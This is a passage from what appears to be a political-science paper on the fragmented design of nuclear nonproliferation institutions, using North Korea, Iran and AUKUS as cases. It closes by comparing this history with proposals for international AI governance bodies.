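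The drafts support Wan's argument. The first mentioned Iran's non-compliance and North Korea's weapons, but the last mentioned neither, Geo News reported. Sethi and Samudra (2026) trace changes to a paragraph on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. The third revision reduced it to a vague mention of "existing and evolving" arrangements, and the fourth omitted it. Russia objected to the text on North Korea, which Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would have adopted a document that left out much of what had happened since 2022.

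As Goodman observes, the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all broke down over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, but this advice is hard to follow. The resolution on the Middle East was part of the bargain that made the treaty permanent, and a conference that reviews compliance can hardly ignore the most serious dispute about it. A change in procedure might help more. Viet asked the parties to agree at least on ways to strengthen the review process, but Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

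### Does shifting weaken the regime?

NATO's governments said in 2017 that the prohibition treaty was at odds with existing disarmament arrangements and risked undermining the NPT. Alter and Meunier give a general reason for such worries. When several agreements cover one subject, obligations become less clear and governments can more easily drop inconvenient ones. A state might claim, for example, that by joining the prohibition treaty it had already met its duty to accept stricter inspections. More forums also mean more meetings, which favour governments with large staffs.

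The nuclear cases give this objection little support. No state has left the NPT in favour of the prohibition treaty, which requires its parties to keep whatever IAEA safeguards they already have. Neither treaty requires the Additional Protocol. The review conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed over Ukraine and Iran, issues that nobody had moved to another forum. Moving the Middle East zone may even have helped the NPT, because the 2022 draft could note the separate talks and states did not have to fight over when to hold them. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since 1996, but the same consensus rule would explain that even if Australia had not bypassed the conference.

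Moving a question to another forum can get a text past a veto, but it does not make the objecting states join. The test ban treaty shows how useful a text can be even so. Since it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly conducted nuclear explosions, and none of them has signed it. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, because the five nuclear-weapon states had largely finished testing and signed partly for that reason. Still, if the question had stayed in Geneva, one government's refusal would have left them with no text to sign. The votes on the prohibition treaty and the Middle East zone did not bring in any of the governments whose weapons were at issue.

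Supporters of the prohibition treaty expect its legal ban to make nuclear weapons gradually harder to justify. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* makes a related argument about moving to another forum. The move leaves both sides worse off at first, and the dissatisfied states' willingness to accept this shows that they are serious, which can lead the others to compromise later. The paper's examples come from development finance and trade in genetically modified organisms.

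Morse and Keohane describe a case in which the other side did give way. The UN Security Council kept a list of suspected terrorists whose assets every country had to freeze, and people on it had no real means of appeal. Sweden and others complained for years with little effect. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's rules for enforcing the list against a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi. In December 2009 the Council created the post of ombudsperson to hear requests for removal, and strengthened it in 2011. By 2013, 26 people or organisations had come off the list through this process, and only three requests had failed.

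The Security Council needed European governments to freeze the assets, so the court's ruling put the freezes at risk. A majority in the General Assembly has no similar cooperation to withhold from the nuclear-weapon states, which can keep their arsenals whatever it adopts. States without nuclear weapons last had such leverage in 1995, when the nuclear-weapon states wanted them to make the NPT permanent. They could regain some by threatening to leave the NPT together, but this would endanger the inspections and the limits on their neighbours that most of them joined the treaty to get.

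## What falls between the nuclear bodies?

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and nearly every nuclear body has handled its case. The IAEA found a flaw in its nuclear material accounts within about two months of starting inspections, which is as well as safeguards have ever worked. North Korea still went on to test six nuclear devices. Its determination explains much of this outcome, but at several points one body knew or controlled something that another body needed.

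### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have brought a safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months. It took more than six years, and no body penalised the delay. It sent the IAEA its first inventory in May 1992 and said that it had reprocessed spent fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon only once, in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste to test this claim. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241, which builds up as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. Plutonium separated three years ago therefore contains about three times as much americium as plutonium separated one year ago. The samples pointed to more than one period of separation, and the plutonium did not match the waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*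 (1993), the Agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

Inspecting two suspected waste sites might have settled the question. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. American satellite pictures later suggested that it had another floor underground. North Korea refused a second visit because the site was military and the IAEA had used information from a third party. Hans Blix replied for the IAEA that a military label does not exempt a site from inspection. He demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and in March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

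On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council. The Council learned that North Korea was in breach and that the IAEA could not verify its material, but not how much plutonium was missing from the accounts, because finding that out required access to the closed sites. Only the Council could order further action. It adopted a resolution by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council voting record, 1993), but the resolution only called on North Korea to comply.

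### A deal with its own organisation

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before its three months' notice ran out. In May 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. The IAEA Board cut off all non-medical aid on 10 June, and North Korea resigned from the Agency three days later. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the United States took over the negotiations.

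The two governments signed the deal that October (text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994). North Korea would freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bomb material. It would also arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The IAEA could monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until just before the new reactors' key nuclear components arrived.

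The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to supply the reactors and the oil. Its charter, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (1995, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database), gave it a board that decided by consensus and a budget of voluntary contributions. KEDO could use a member's information only for its own purposes and could not publish it without that member's consent. The European Union joined the board in 1997.

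KEDO had what North Korea wanted, and the IAEA knew what North Korea still had to prove, so the deal depended on their timetables fitting together, but they didn't fit. In September 2000 the Agency estimated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's initial inventory, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. KEDO planned to deliver the first key components in mid-2005, so the checks had to begin by mid-2002. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea still refused to discuss a programme of work. It had already tied the preservation of evidence to progress on its deal with the United States, as the IAEA (1996) reported to the UN.

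In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The freeze did not cover enrichment, and the IAEA lacked the access to look for it. KEDO's board suspended oil shipments from December. North Korea gave the suspension as its reason for ending the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. When the IAEA objected, North Korea replied that the freeze was "not pursuant to any agreement or safeguards accord with the IAEA" but to its deal with Washington, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

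The IAEA had always regarded its monitoring as part of its rights under the safeguards agreement. North Korea nonetheless cut the seals on a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods and told the inspectors to leave. Its pretext was a decision by KEDO's board, on which the IAEA had no seat.

KEDO outlived the deal by more than three years. Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* reports that Washington repeatedly tried to end the reactor project and South Korea resisted, so the board suspended construction a year at a time. The board ended the project on 31 May 2006, a little over four months before North Korea's first nuclear test.

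### A withdrawal that nobody ruled on

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other governments counted a new three-month notice period, ending on 10 April.

No body decided who was right, or whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA held that it could not determine any state's membership because it is not a party to the treaty. The three depositary governments disagreed and the Security Council gave no guidance, according to Arms Control Today's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. So the question fell to László Molnár of Hungary, who was chairing a preparatory meeting in Geneva. He announced that he would not open a debate and would keep North Korea's nameplate "temporarily, in his custody", as the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Report of the Preparatory Committee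 on its second session* (2003) records. The usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

Whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT mattered legally because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it is a party. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. In April the Council's members expressed "concern" but took no further action. After the first test, in October 2006, the Council avoided the question by ordering North Korea to obey the NPT's obligations whatever its status. A ruling in 2003 would probably not have brought the inspectors back, but the next government that wants to leave can point out that North Korea faced no collective decision for more than three years.

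### Six tests and the end of the sanctions panel

The CTBTO's stations recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests, and the members of the Security Council acted on the CTBTO's data, their own seismic records and North Korea's announcements.

| Test | Sanctions resolution that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 |
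| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 |

The Council adopted all six resolutions unanimously. The first barred every UN member from selling North Korea the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, so the group's guidelines, which are otherwise voluntary, became binding law for sales to North Korea. Detection took only hours, so the delays mostly reflect how long the United States and China needed to agree on the text.

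Inspectors returned for a while between North Korea's first two nuclear tests. In the Six-Party Talks, the United States, China, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas agreed that North Korea would shut down Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. The talks had no budget, and the Agency's Board authorised the work only "subject to the availability of funds" (IAEA, 2007). A year later the director general was still asking for money. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors left on 16 April and have not been back. In a 2022 report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's director general said that without access the Agency could not confirm what any site was for, or whether it was running.

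The Council set up a panel of experts in June 2009 to find out how North Korea was evading sanctions. The panel examined seized cargo, traced ships and front companies, and asked governments for explanations. It reported to a committee of all fifteen Council members that worked by consensus, so one government could hold up its findings. The committee never published the panel's 2011 report (UN Panel of Experts, 2011), because its members disagreed.

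By early 2024 the panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. On 28 March 13 members voted to renew the panel's mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia said it objected because sanctions against North Korea should have an expiry date, but the investigation was the more likely motive. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to breaking a security camera to avoid being caught.

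The sanctions have no expiry date, so Russia could not end them by veto, but no UN body now collects evidence about who is breaking them. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. They can publish what they find, but without a UN mandate they cannot expect a reply when they ask Russia or China for an explanation. Meanwhile, Grossi has reported a "very serious increase" in North Korea's capabilities, according to Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*.

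### Designing a bomb without nuclear material

North Korea was practising with conventional explosives long before its first nuclear test. South Korean intelligence officials told their parliament in 2003 that it had carried out about 70 conventional explosive tests since the 1980s. A plutonium bomb needs a shell of explosive that squeezes the metal evenly from all sides, and engineers can develop the shell using a substitute for the plutonium, such as natural uranium or tungsten.

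This work probably breaks the NPT if its purpose is a weapon. Article II bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the American official William Foster told the Senate in 1968 that the ban covered components with no use except in a bomb. But the treaty assigns nobody to check for such work. Safeguards agreements are for verifying that states do not divert nuclear material. The Additional Protocol also covers research done without such material, but only research on the fuel cycle, such as enrichment. The test-ban treaty covers only nuclear explosions. Suppliers may notice an order for detonators or high-speed cameras, and intelligence agencies look for the rest.

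The IAEA has tried to work around this by arguing that evidence of weapon design bears on whether a state has hidden material. From 2008 it pressed Iran about what it called "possible military dimensions", and the IAEA (2011) recorded long correspondence about proposed visits. Iran replied that such questions lay outside the Agency's mandate. The Agency needed a special arrangement to get into the Parchin military site in 2015. Under a draft transcribed by the Associated Press (2015), Iranian staff would take the samples themselves. The IAEA concluded that December that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons work until 2003, and the Board closed the matter. The Joint Commission set up by the 2015 deal briefly had a say over some of these activities, but nobody has taken over that role.

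Some people defend the gap because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without the material, so controlling the material may be enough. A team able to recognise a warhead design would also need weapons specialists, who might spread what they know. The first argument was good when a new proliferator needed years to produce the material. It is weaker for a country that already holds hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, because most of the remaining work is design.

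### Fuel for submarines

A submarine reactor is military but not a weapon, so neither the NPT's ban on weapons nor its safeguards on peaceful activities covers it. A state may therefore withdraw uranium from inspection to power a warship. Several western European governments were interested in nuclear ships in the 1960s and wanted to keep this option.

The committee that drafted the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), tried to limit the exemption in paragraph 14:

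1. The state tells the IAEA about the planned activity, promises not to use the material in weapons, and confirms that it has not already pledged the material to peaceful use only.
2. The state and the Agency agree on when inspection will stop and resume. The Agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets.
3. While the material is exempt, the state keeps the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition.
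4. Inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

No state has yet used this procedure. Canada planned nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan in 1989. Australia may be the first. In September 2021 it announced the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, under which it is to receive American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a joint design. The reactors in these submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. By outside estimates, one submarine holds a few hundred kilograms of this fuel, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

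China has argued that the transfer breaks the NPT and that all IAEA members should negotiate the terms. The three partners reply that the treaty allows it and that the arrangement is a matter for Australia and the IAEA, which began talks. They have promised that the reactors will arrive as sealed, welded units, and that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Someone who cut open a reactor would still have to process the fuel chemically before using it in a bomb, and the boat would be out of service.

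The risk in Australia's case is therefore low. The precedent is more worrying, because Australia will receive finished reactors while others would make their own fuel. Brazil has been building a submarine for years and has opened talks with the IAEA on a similar arrangement, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned nuclear propulsion for ships. A country with its own enrichment plant could declare highly enriched uranium for a fleet it never finishes. How much this matters depends on whether the IAEA can still inspect the fuel factory and measure each core before it goes into a boat. Paragraph 14 leaves that to negotiation, so the first arrangement will matter unusually as a precedent. It is also unsettled whether the IAEA's Board must approve the arrangement or only receive it.

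### Information that stays where it is

The Nuclear Suppliers Group still does not share its notices of refused sales with the IAEA, although a refused order can point to a plant that no inspector has seen. In April 2003 the German authorities had a ship stopped near the Suez Canal that was carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes, suitable for centrifuge housings and apparently bound for North Korea. Some governments now voluntarily pass refused enquiries to the IAEA, but each chooses which ones to send.

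The CTBTO faces a different obstacle, because it sends its data to signatory governments and the IAEA is not a government. The treaty encourages cooperation with the Agency, but the conference of its parties must approve any substantial agreement, and that conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. The signatories made an exception after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and let the IAEA have radioactivity readings from the network. The IAEA probably loses little by not having this data in normal times, because stations that measure xenon are good at detecting fission but provide little evidence of reprocessing old fuel. Reprocessing gives off mainly krypton, since most of the xenon has decayed by then.

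Information moves just as slowly from the IAEA to export officials. States give the agency accounts of their nuclear material in confidence, so an official deciding on a licence cannot ask what the agency's inspectors have seen at the buyer's plant.

In practice, national governments connect the bodies. The United States receives the CTBTO's data, the suppliers' notices and the IAEA Board's confidential reports, and adds its own satellite pictures. A small country may receive most of the same material but have no one to put it together. The IAEA therefore depends on tips from powerful governments, and the accused state can dismiss the evidence as coming from a hostile country, as North Korea did in 1993.

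### Does separation contain failure?

Having separate bodies may also allow some to keep working when another fails. On 22 May 2026 the NPT's review conference collapsed, largely over a paragraph on Iran. Nineteen days later the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors went on working in other countries, and the test-ban stations kept transmitting. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had tried to remove language supporting the test-ban treaty from the conference's final draft. Most states resisted, but the stations' operation did not depend on the outcome.

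North Korea gives better evidence. Its resignation from the IAEA in 1994 did not cancel its safeguards agreement, which rests on the NPT. After it expelled the inspectors in 2009, seismic stations in other countries, which it could not shut down, recorded five more tests. If a single organisation had handled both inspections and test monitoring with North Korea as a member, quitting might have ended both sets of obligations, although the stations would still have detected the explosions.

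It is less clear that having separate organisations protected the inspections. Safeguards agreements have no expiry date, so no review conference has to renew them, and a single organisation could have the same rule. The IAEA's own General Conference has argued bitterly over Israel for years without interrupting inspections.

Separation also did not stop states from retaliating against one body for another's decision. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in response to KEDO's decision on oil in 2002 and again in response to the Security Council's condemnation in 2009. Iran cancelled its Cairo agreement with the Agency after a resolution by the Agency's Board in 2025. A state that cannot retaliate against the Council can easily refuse entry to inspectors. Inspectors may therefore lose access when a body imposes a penalty, but not when a conference is deadlocked. The CTBTO avoided this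 retaliation because it had no stations in North Korea.

The same governments also pay for and run the separate bodies. The United States provides about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and more than a fifth of the CTBTO's, so one decision in Washington could damage both. Governments can carry a position from one body to another. Russia ended the sanctions panel in 2024, and at the 2026 review conference, Chatham House reports, it pressed to delete text on North Korea's weapons. Russia thus protected North Korea in two bodies with different members and rules.

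Containment is weakest at the Security Council, because most cases end there and no other body can take its place. Wasil found the same weakness in chemical weapons control, where inspectors established that Syria was in breach but Russian support blocked tougher measures in the Council. Governments can impose their own sanctions, and the eleven that replaced the UN panel on North Korea have continued some of its work. But their findings are not binding, and North Korea's main partners are the two permanent Council members that did not join them.

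## Was the division of nuclear governance designed?

If governments planned the division of nuclear governance, they may have knowingly accepted the gaps between the bodies in exchange for something else. If nobody planned it, both the gaps and any benefits of separation are partly accidental. Political scientists have three main explanations of how international institutions get their shape, and each fits part of the nuclear record.

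### Reaction, design and fitting in

The simplest explanation is that governments built nuclear institutions by reacting to things that went wrong. *Dynamics of Normative Change for International Nuclear Export Controls* traces such a cycle among nuclear suppliers. India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991 each started a dispute over whether export rules were adequate, and each time the suppliers agreed to strengthen them. Smetana and O'Mahoney (2022) use the same two cases to argue that violations can benefit the NPT, which they treat as a largely "antifragile" system, meaning that under certain conditions a violation helps it learn and adapt.

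Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, start from the opposite assumption. They assume that states build institutions deliberately to advance their own goals, so differences between institutions "are not random". They expect the problem that states face to shape five features of an institution: who belongs, how many issues it covers, how much work a central body does, who controls decisions, and how the rules can change. For example, they expect states to centralise the collection of information when they cannot see what others are doing, and to keep membership small when the temptation to cheat is strong. One of their examples of deliberate bundling is the NPT, which offered peaceful nuclear technology as a side payment to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

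Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, argue that new rules take their shape largely from the old ones they have to fit around, and object that most studies of institutions assume negotiators start with a clean slate. Ozone negotiators in the 1980s nearly did, because no international rules on the harmful chemicals existed, so they could write precise limits and timetables. Trade negotiators who took up property rights in plants at about the same time had to work around an agreement that gave plant breeders rights and a UN declaration that treated the same plants as the common heritage of mankind. They settled for a vague rule that countries must protect new plant varieties by patents or by some other "effective" system.

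### Shocks and responses

| Shock | Response | Alternative on offer | Who decided | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | International ownership of dangerous plants (the Baruch Plan) | Twelve negotiating states, led by the United States | 12 |
| China's first test, 1964 | NPT with IAEA inspection, 1968 | Inspection of western Europe by Euratom alone | The United States and the Soviet Union | 4 |
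| India's test, 1974 | NSG guidelines, 1978 | Relying on the Zangger Committee | Seven suppliers, later fifteen | 4 |
| Israel's bombing of an inspected Iraqi reactor, 1981 | No treaty | A ban on attacking nuclear plants | Geneva disarmament conference, by consensus | None in 45 years |
| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | NSG dual-use controls, 1992 | Separate national lists | NSG members, by consensus | 1 |
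| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | Special inspections under existing agreements | IAEA Board | 6 |
| Iran's hidden plants, 2002 | Iran deal, 2015 | A complete halt to enrichment | Seven governments and the EU | 13 |
| Khan network, 2003 | Resolution 1540, 2004 | A treaty negotiated by all states | Fifteen Security Council members | Under 1 |
| North Korea's withdrawal, 2003 | No ruling and no new rule on withdrawal | Penalties for leaving after a breach | NPT parties, by consensus | None in 23 years |
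| None | CTBTO, 1996 | A department of the IAEA | Geneva conference, then the General Assembly | Not applicable |

Reaction explains the middle of this table fairly well, but the edges less so. Suppliers probably would not have met in London in 1975 without India's test, and the IAEA's Board probably would not have approved the Additional Protocol without Iraq's secret weapons programme. But the IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and its immediate origin was a speech by Eisenhower, not a disaster.

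Even the quick responses were less reactive than their dates suggest. President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for what became Resolution 1540 in September 2003, when the public still knew little of Khan's network and a month before officials diverted the ship that was taking centrifuge parts to Libya. Ireland first proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, six years before China's test. In both cases, the shock gave governments a reason to adopt an existing proposal.

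Several bodies were created without any shock prompting them, including the test-ban organisation, the Zangger Committee, and the joint inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil set up as their relations improved.

The number of parties that must agree seems to matter as much as the size of the shock. The fifteen members of the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 about six months after the ship was caught, while the NPT's parties have agreed on nothing about withdrawal since 2003. Koremenos and colleagues expect this, because every extra party makes negotiation slower and harder. The Iran deal is an exception, since it had only eight participants, but for most of the thirteen years the governments disagreed about whether Iran could enrich uranium.

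### Did the form suit the problem?

No conference planned the division of inspection, test monitoring, export control and treaty review among four bodies. The only plan for the whole field was an American one of 1946, which would have given nearly everything to a single authority. Governments came closest to a planned division in 1978, but it covered only disarmament talks. A special session of the UN General Assembly assigned debate to a revived Disarmament Commission and negotiation to the Geneva committee that became the Conference on Disarmament.

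Giovannini and Nelson, two arms control researchers who reviewed twenty years of institution-building, see little merit in the idea that the nuclear-weapon states and non-governmental organisations crafted the nuclear governance agenda "by direct design". They do accept that the agenda has leaned towards those states' non-proliferation goals.

Governments did choose some parts of the system carefully. They bargained at length over the NPT's use of the IAEA and the rules for the Council of the test-ban organisation (CTBTO). Some of these choices match what Koremenos and colleagues would predict. The IAEA and the CTBTO both centrally collect information on behaviour that states cannot easily observe for themselves. The State Department's decision to invite only a few countries to the first London meetings also fits.

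Other choices fit Koremenos and colleagues' theory badly. Suppliers were strongly tempted to undercut one another, so the theory would lead us to expect a central body to watch for cheating. France objected, and the suppliers created none. Koremenos and colleagues also suggest that states unwilling to give up the bomb generally stay out of the NPT instead of joining and breaking it. India, Israel and Pakistan did stay out, but Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and then ran secret weapons programmes.

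The test-ban treaty's entry-into-force rule is even harder to explain as design, because Britain, China and Russia insisted on it and it has kept their own treaty out of force. Koremenos and colleagues accept that states make mistakes, and perhaps these three misjudged India. Some of them may also have cared little whether the treaty took effect.

Rules made in reaction to events can still be designed, however. Koremenos and colleagues count it as design when states modify an institution in stages, copy one that works elsewhere, or respond deliberately to new circumstances. By that standard, the Additional Protocol was both a reaction to Iraq and a piece of design. Almost any negotiated rule would also qualify, which makes the design explanation hard to refute. Koremenos and colleagues exclude crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones, but that rules out few cases here,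 since most of the responses in the table took years.

A planner might still have had a good reason to separate the nuclear bodies. Koremenos and colleagues argue that states do not link all issues together because linking makes agreements harder to negotiate, gives more governments a chance to hold out for concessions, and lets failure in one issue spread to the rest. India's attempt to tie the test ban to a disarmament timetable illustrates the danger of hold-outs. But the recorded arguments over the test-ban body were mostly about cost, expertise and seats. If separation does keep one body's failure from spreading to the others, that was probably a by-product.

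### New rules around old ones

Existing institutions explain the form of several responses better than the shock or the problem does. Governments that were in a hurry or lacked agreement used what they already had: the IAEA's inspectors for the NPT, the Zangger Committee's list for the London guidelines, and the suppliers' lists for Resolution 1540.

Raustiala and Victor also found that negotiators who fear a clash between agreements write "savings clauses" to keep the new rules from disturbing the old. Resolution 1540 has one, so it does not alter states' rights and duties under the NPT or the responsibilities of the IAEA. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons instead preserves its parties' earlier obligations only where they are consistent with it, which helps explain why NATO governments saw the treaty as a challenge to the existing arrangements.

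The test ban is harder to explain as building on existing institutions, because its negotiators turned down the IAEA's offer and followed the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead. They were still drawing on earlier work, but if any earlier institution can count as the influence, the explanation rules out very little. It would be more useful if it could predict which existing body negotiators will turn to. Raustiala and Victor do not claim that old rules settle everything. In the case they study, governments moved from treating plants as common heritage to treating them as property, even though the old rules slowed and complicated each step.

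### The crises that created nothing

Anyone who starts from today's nuclear bodies and looks backwards will find a crisis behind most of them, and may conclude that crises produce institutions. This method leaves out every crisis that produced nothing. The table contains eight separate shocks, since Iraq appears twice, and six of them led to a new body, rule or agreement. At least three more belong on the list:

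- In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash off southern Africa, which many analysts still think was a nuclear test.
- By 1979 Western governments knew that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant.
- In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and by the end of the year the United States had waived nearly all the sanctions it had imposed in response.

None of these events led to a new international body or a new binding rule, so the share falls to six out of eleven. This figure is rough because it depends on what counts as a shock, and adding more forgotten crises would probably lower it further.

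India and Pakistan were both outside the NPT, and both used foreign technology to get the bomb. India's test brought the suppliers together within a year, but Pakistan's enrichment plant never did. The danger from Pakistan was easier to ignore because it had not yet exploded anything, but the response also depended heavily on whether a powerful government wanted one. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed large-scale aid.

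The same problem weakens the claim that violations strengthen the regime. The cases of India in 1974 and Iraq in 1991 both led to stronger rules, so they can show that a violation sometimes helps but not how often. Smetana and O'Mahoney limit their claim to "certain conditions", and identifying those conditions would also require cases where a violation did not lead to stronger rules, such as North Korea's withdrawal.

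A list of existing bodies also leaves out those that closed. The two commissions for Iraq, the organisation that was building North Korea's reactors, the UN panel on North Korean sanctions and the Iran deal's Joint Commission have all closed or stopped working. Each dealt with a single country, and the general bodies have lasted much longer. Counting only the bodies that still exist makes nuclear institutions look more durable than they are.

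Disarmament has the opposite pattern, in which institutions keep multiplying but produce very few results. Egeland (2017) points out that no multilateral negotiation has directly led to the dismantling of a single warhead. The paper identifies three waves of new forums, in 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17, and links them to crises of legitimacy. Unlike a nuclear test or a secret plant, these crises come from other states' doubts about the nuclear order itself. That would help explain the prohibition treaty, which followed no single violation. A defender of rational design could reply that the forums serve a purpose other than disarmament, by giving dissatisfied states a reason to stay in that order.

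### What an unplanned division can prove

On this evidence, shocks explain much of the timing, existing institutions explain much of the form, and deliberate bargaining explains the details inside each body. Powerful governments strongly influenced which shocks got a response. None of this amounts to a plan for dividing the work. The division is therefore evidence of what the United States and the Soviet Union would accept in 1968, what seven suppliers would accept in 1975, and what the nuclear-weapon states would accept in 1996, rather than evidence that specialised bodies work best.

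No international inspectorate for warheads exists because the governments that have them never agreed to one, so its absence does not show that the job is unnecessary or impossible. Likewise, the existence of the CTBTO does not show that an IAEA department would have been worse at monitoring for nuclear tests.

The best objection is that an arrangement can work well without anybody having planned it. Koremenos and colleagues note that states drop institutions that serve them badly, as rich countries did when they moved patent rules into trade talks. On this argument, the nuclear bodies have lasted for decades because they suit the work. But their survival is weak evidence of that, because nobody has run a rival to the IAEA. Koremenos and colleagues also stress how hard institutions are to change, citing Japan and Germany, which still lack permanent seats on the Security Council because of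 decisions that others made in 1944 and 1945.

Kaplow (2014) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that an organisation can persist despite low compliance without its members trying to redesign it. Rational design also does not easily explain why compliance rises and falls when the rules stay the same. Kaplow argues that states look at an institution's track record and are more willing to comply when they see others complying. The paper reports strong support for this in data on violations of the non-proliferation rules. If that is right, the nuclear bodies work partly because of their history, and a new organisation with identical rules would start without it.

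The history of nuclear governance is more useful for predicting how AI governance will develop than for deciding how it should be organised. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI governance to emerge from "the cumulative efforts of disparate actors", without central direction. Nuclear governance developed in much the same way, so the forecast is reasonable. The paper also argues that a division of labour would suit AI better than a single institution. That may be true, but the nuclear case cannot confirm it, because governments rejected a single authority in 1946 and there is no record of how one would have worked.

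## Which AI proposals divide the work as the nuclear regime does?

Most AI governance proposals modeled on nuclear governance copy only the IAEA and give its AI counterpart nearly all the work. A few would divide the work, and the one closest to the nuclear arrangement pairs an inspection agency with a separate agreement on trade in advanced computer chips. No government has adopted any of these plans, although some of their parts, such as export controls on chips, already exist.

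### One agency or several

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them by function into seven models. The table shows how many proposals the paper describes under each model and which nuclear examples it connects with that model.

| Model | Proposals described | Nuclear examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | 6 | None |
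| Building political consensus and norms | 6 | None |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | 6 | IAEA |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | 19, of which 4 are confidence-building measures | IAEA, NPT, NSG, CTBTO, the American plan of 1946 |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | 2 | The 1986 convention on early notice of nuclear accidents |
| Joint research | 11 | The American plan of 1946 |
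| Sharing benefits and access | 5 | The IAEA's fuel bank |

These counts are approximate. They add up to 55 instead of 49 because some proposals appear under two models and some are agreements with no institution of their own. Enforcement is still clearly the most common model, with about a third of the total, and it has the most nuclear examples.

Most of the enforcement proposals would create a single agency. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues called for an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their use. The campaign group PauseAI wanted an agency to approve large training runs (the computations that produce new models) and the release of the finished systems. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked for a treaty to set up an International AI Safety Agency, modelled on the NPT and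 the IAEA. Nindler's earlier proposal drew on the IAEA and the CTBTO but gave all the work to one enforcement agency, which could in extreme cases ask the Security Council to authorise force.

Several of these agencies would be much stronger than the IAEA, which cannot license a reactor or order a state to close one. An agency that approves training runs would be more like the authority that Oppenheimer's group proposed in 1946. A few authors would return fully to that plan. Miotti proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with a ban on large training runs everywhere else. Dewey suggested an international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, and conceded that it might be politically impossible.

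Plans with several bodies are more common than the table suggests, because Maas and Villalobos sort by function, which splits each plan among several models. Kemp and colleagues, for instance, wanted a scientific panel, a coordinator for international AI law and a UN research organisation. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a scientific body, a board to respond to crises and a separate arrangement between the United States and China. In Whitfield's plan, a parliamentary assembly supervises an inspecting authority, mainly for military AI, and an expert panel advises it.

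Bremmer and Suleyman modeled their scientific body on the climate panel, and Whitfield's plan follows the UN climate convention. Neither plan has one body make trade conditional on another's findings, as the NSG does with the IAEA's.

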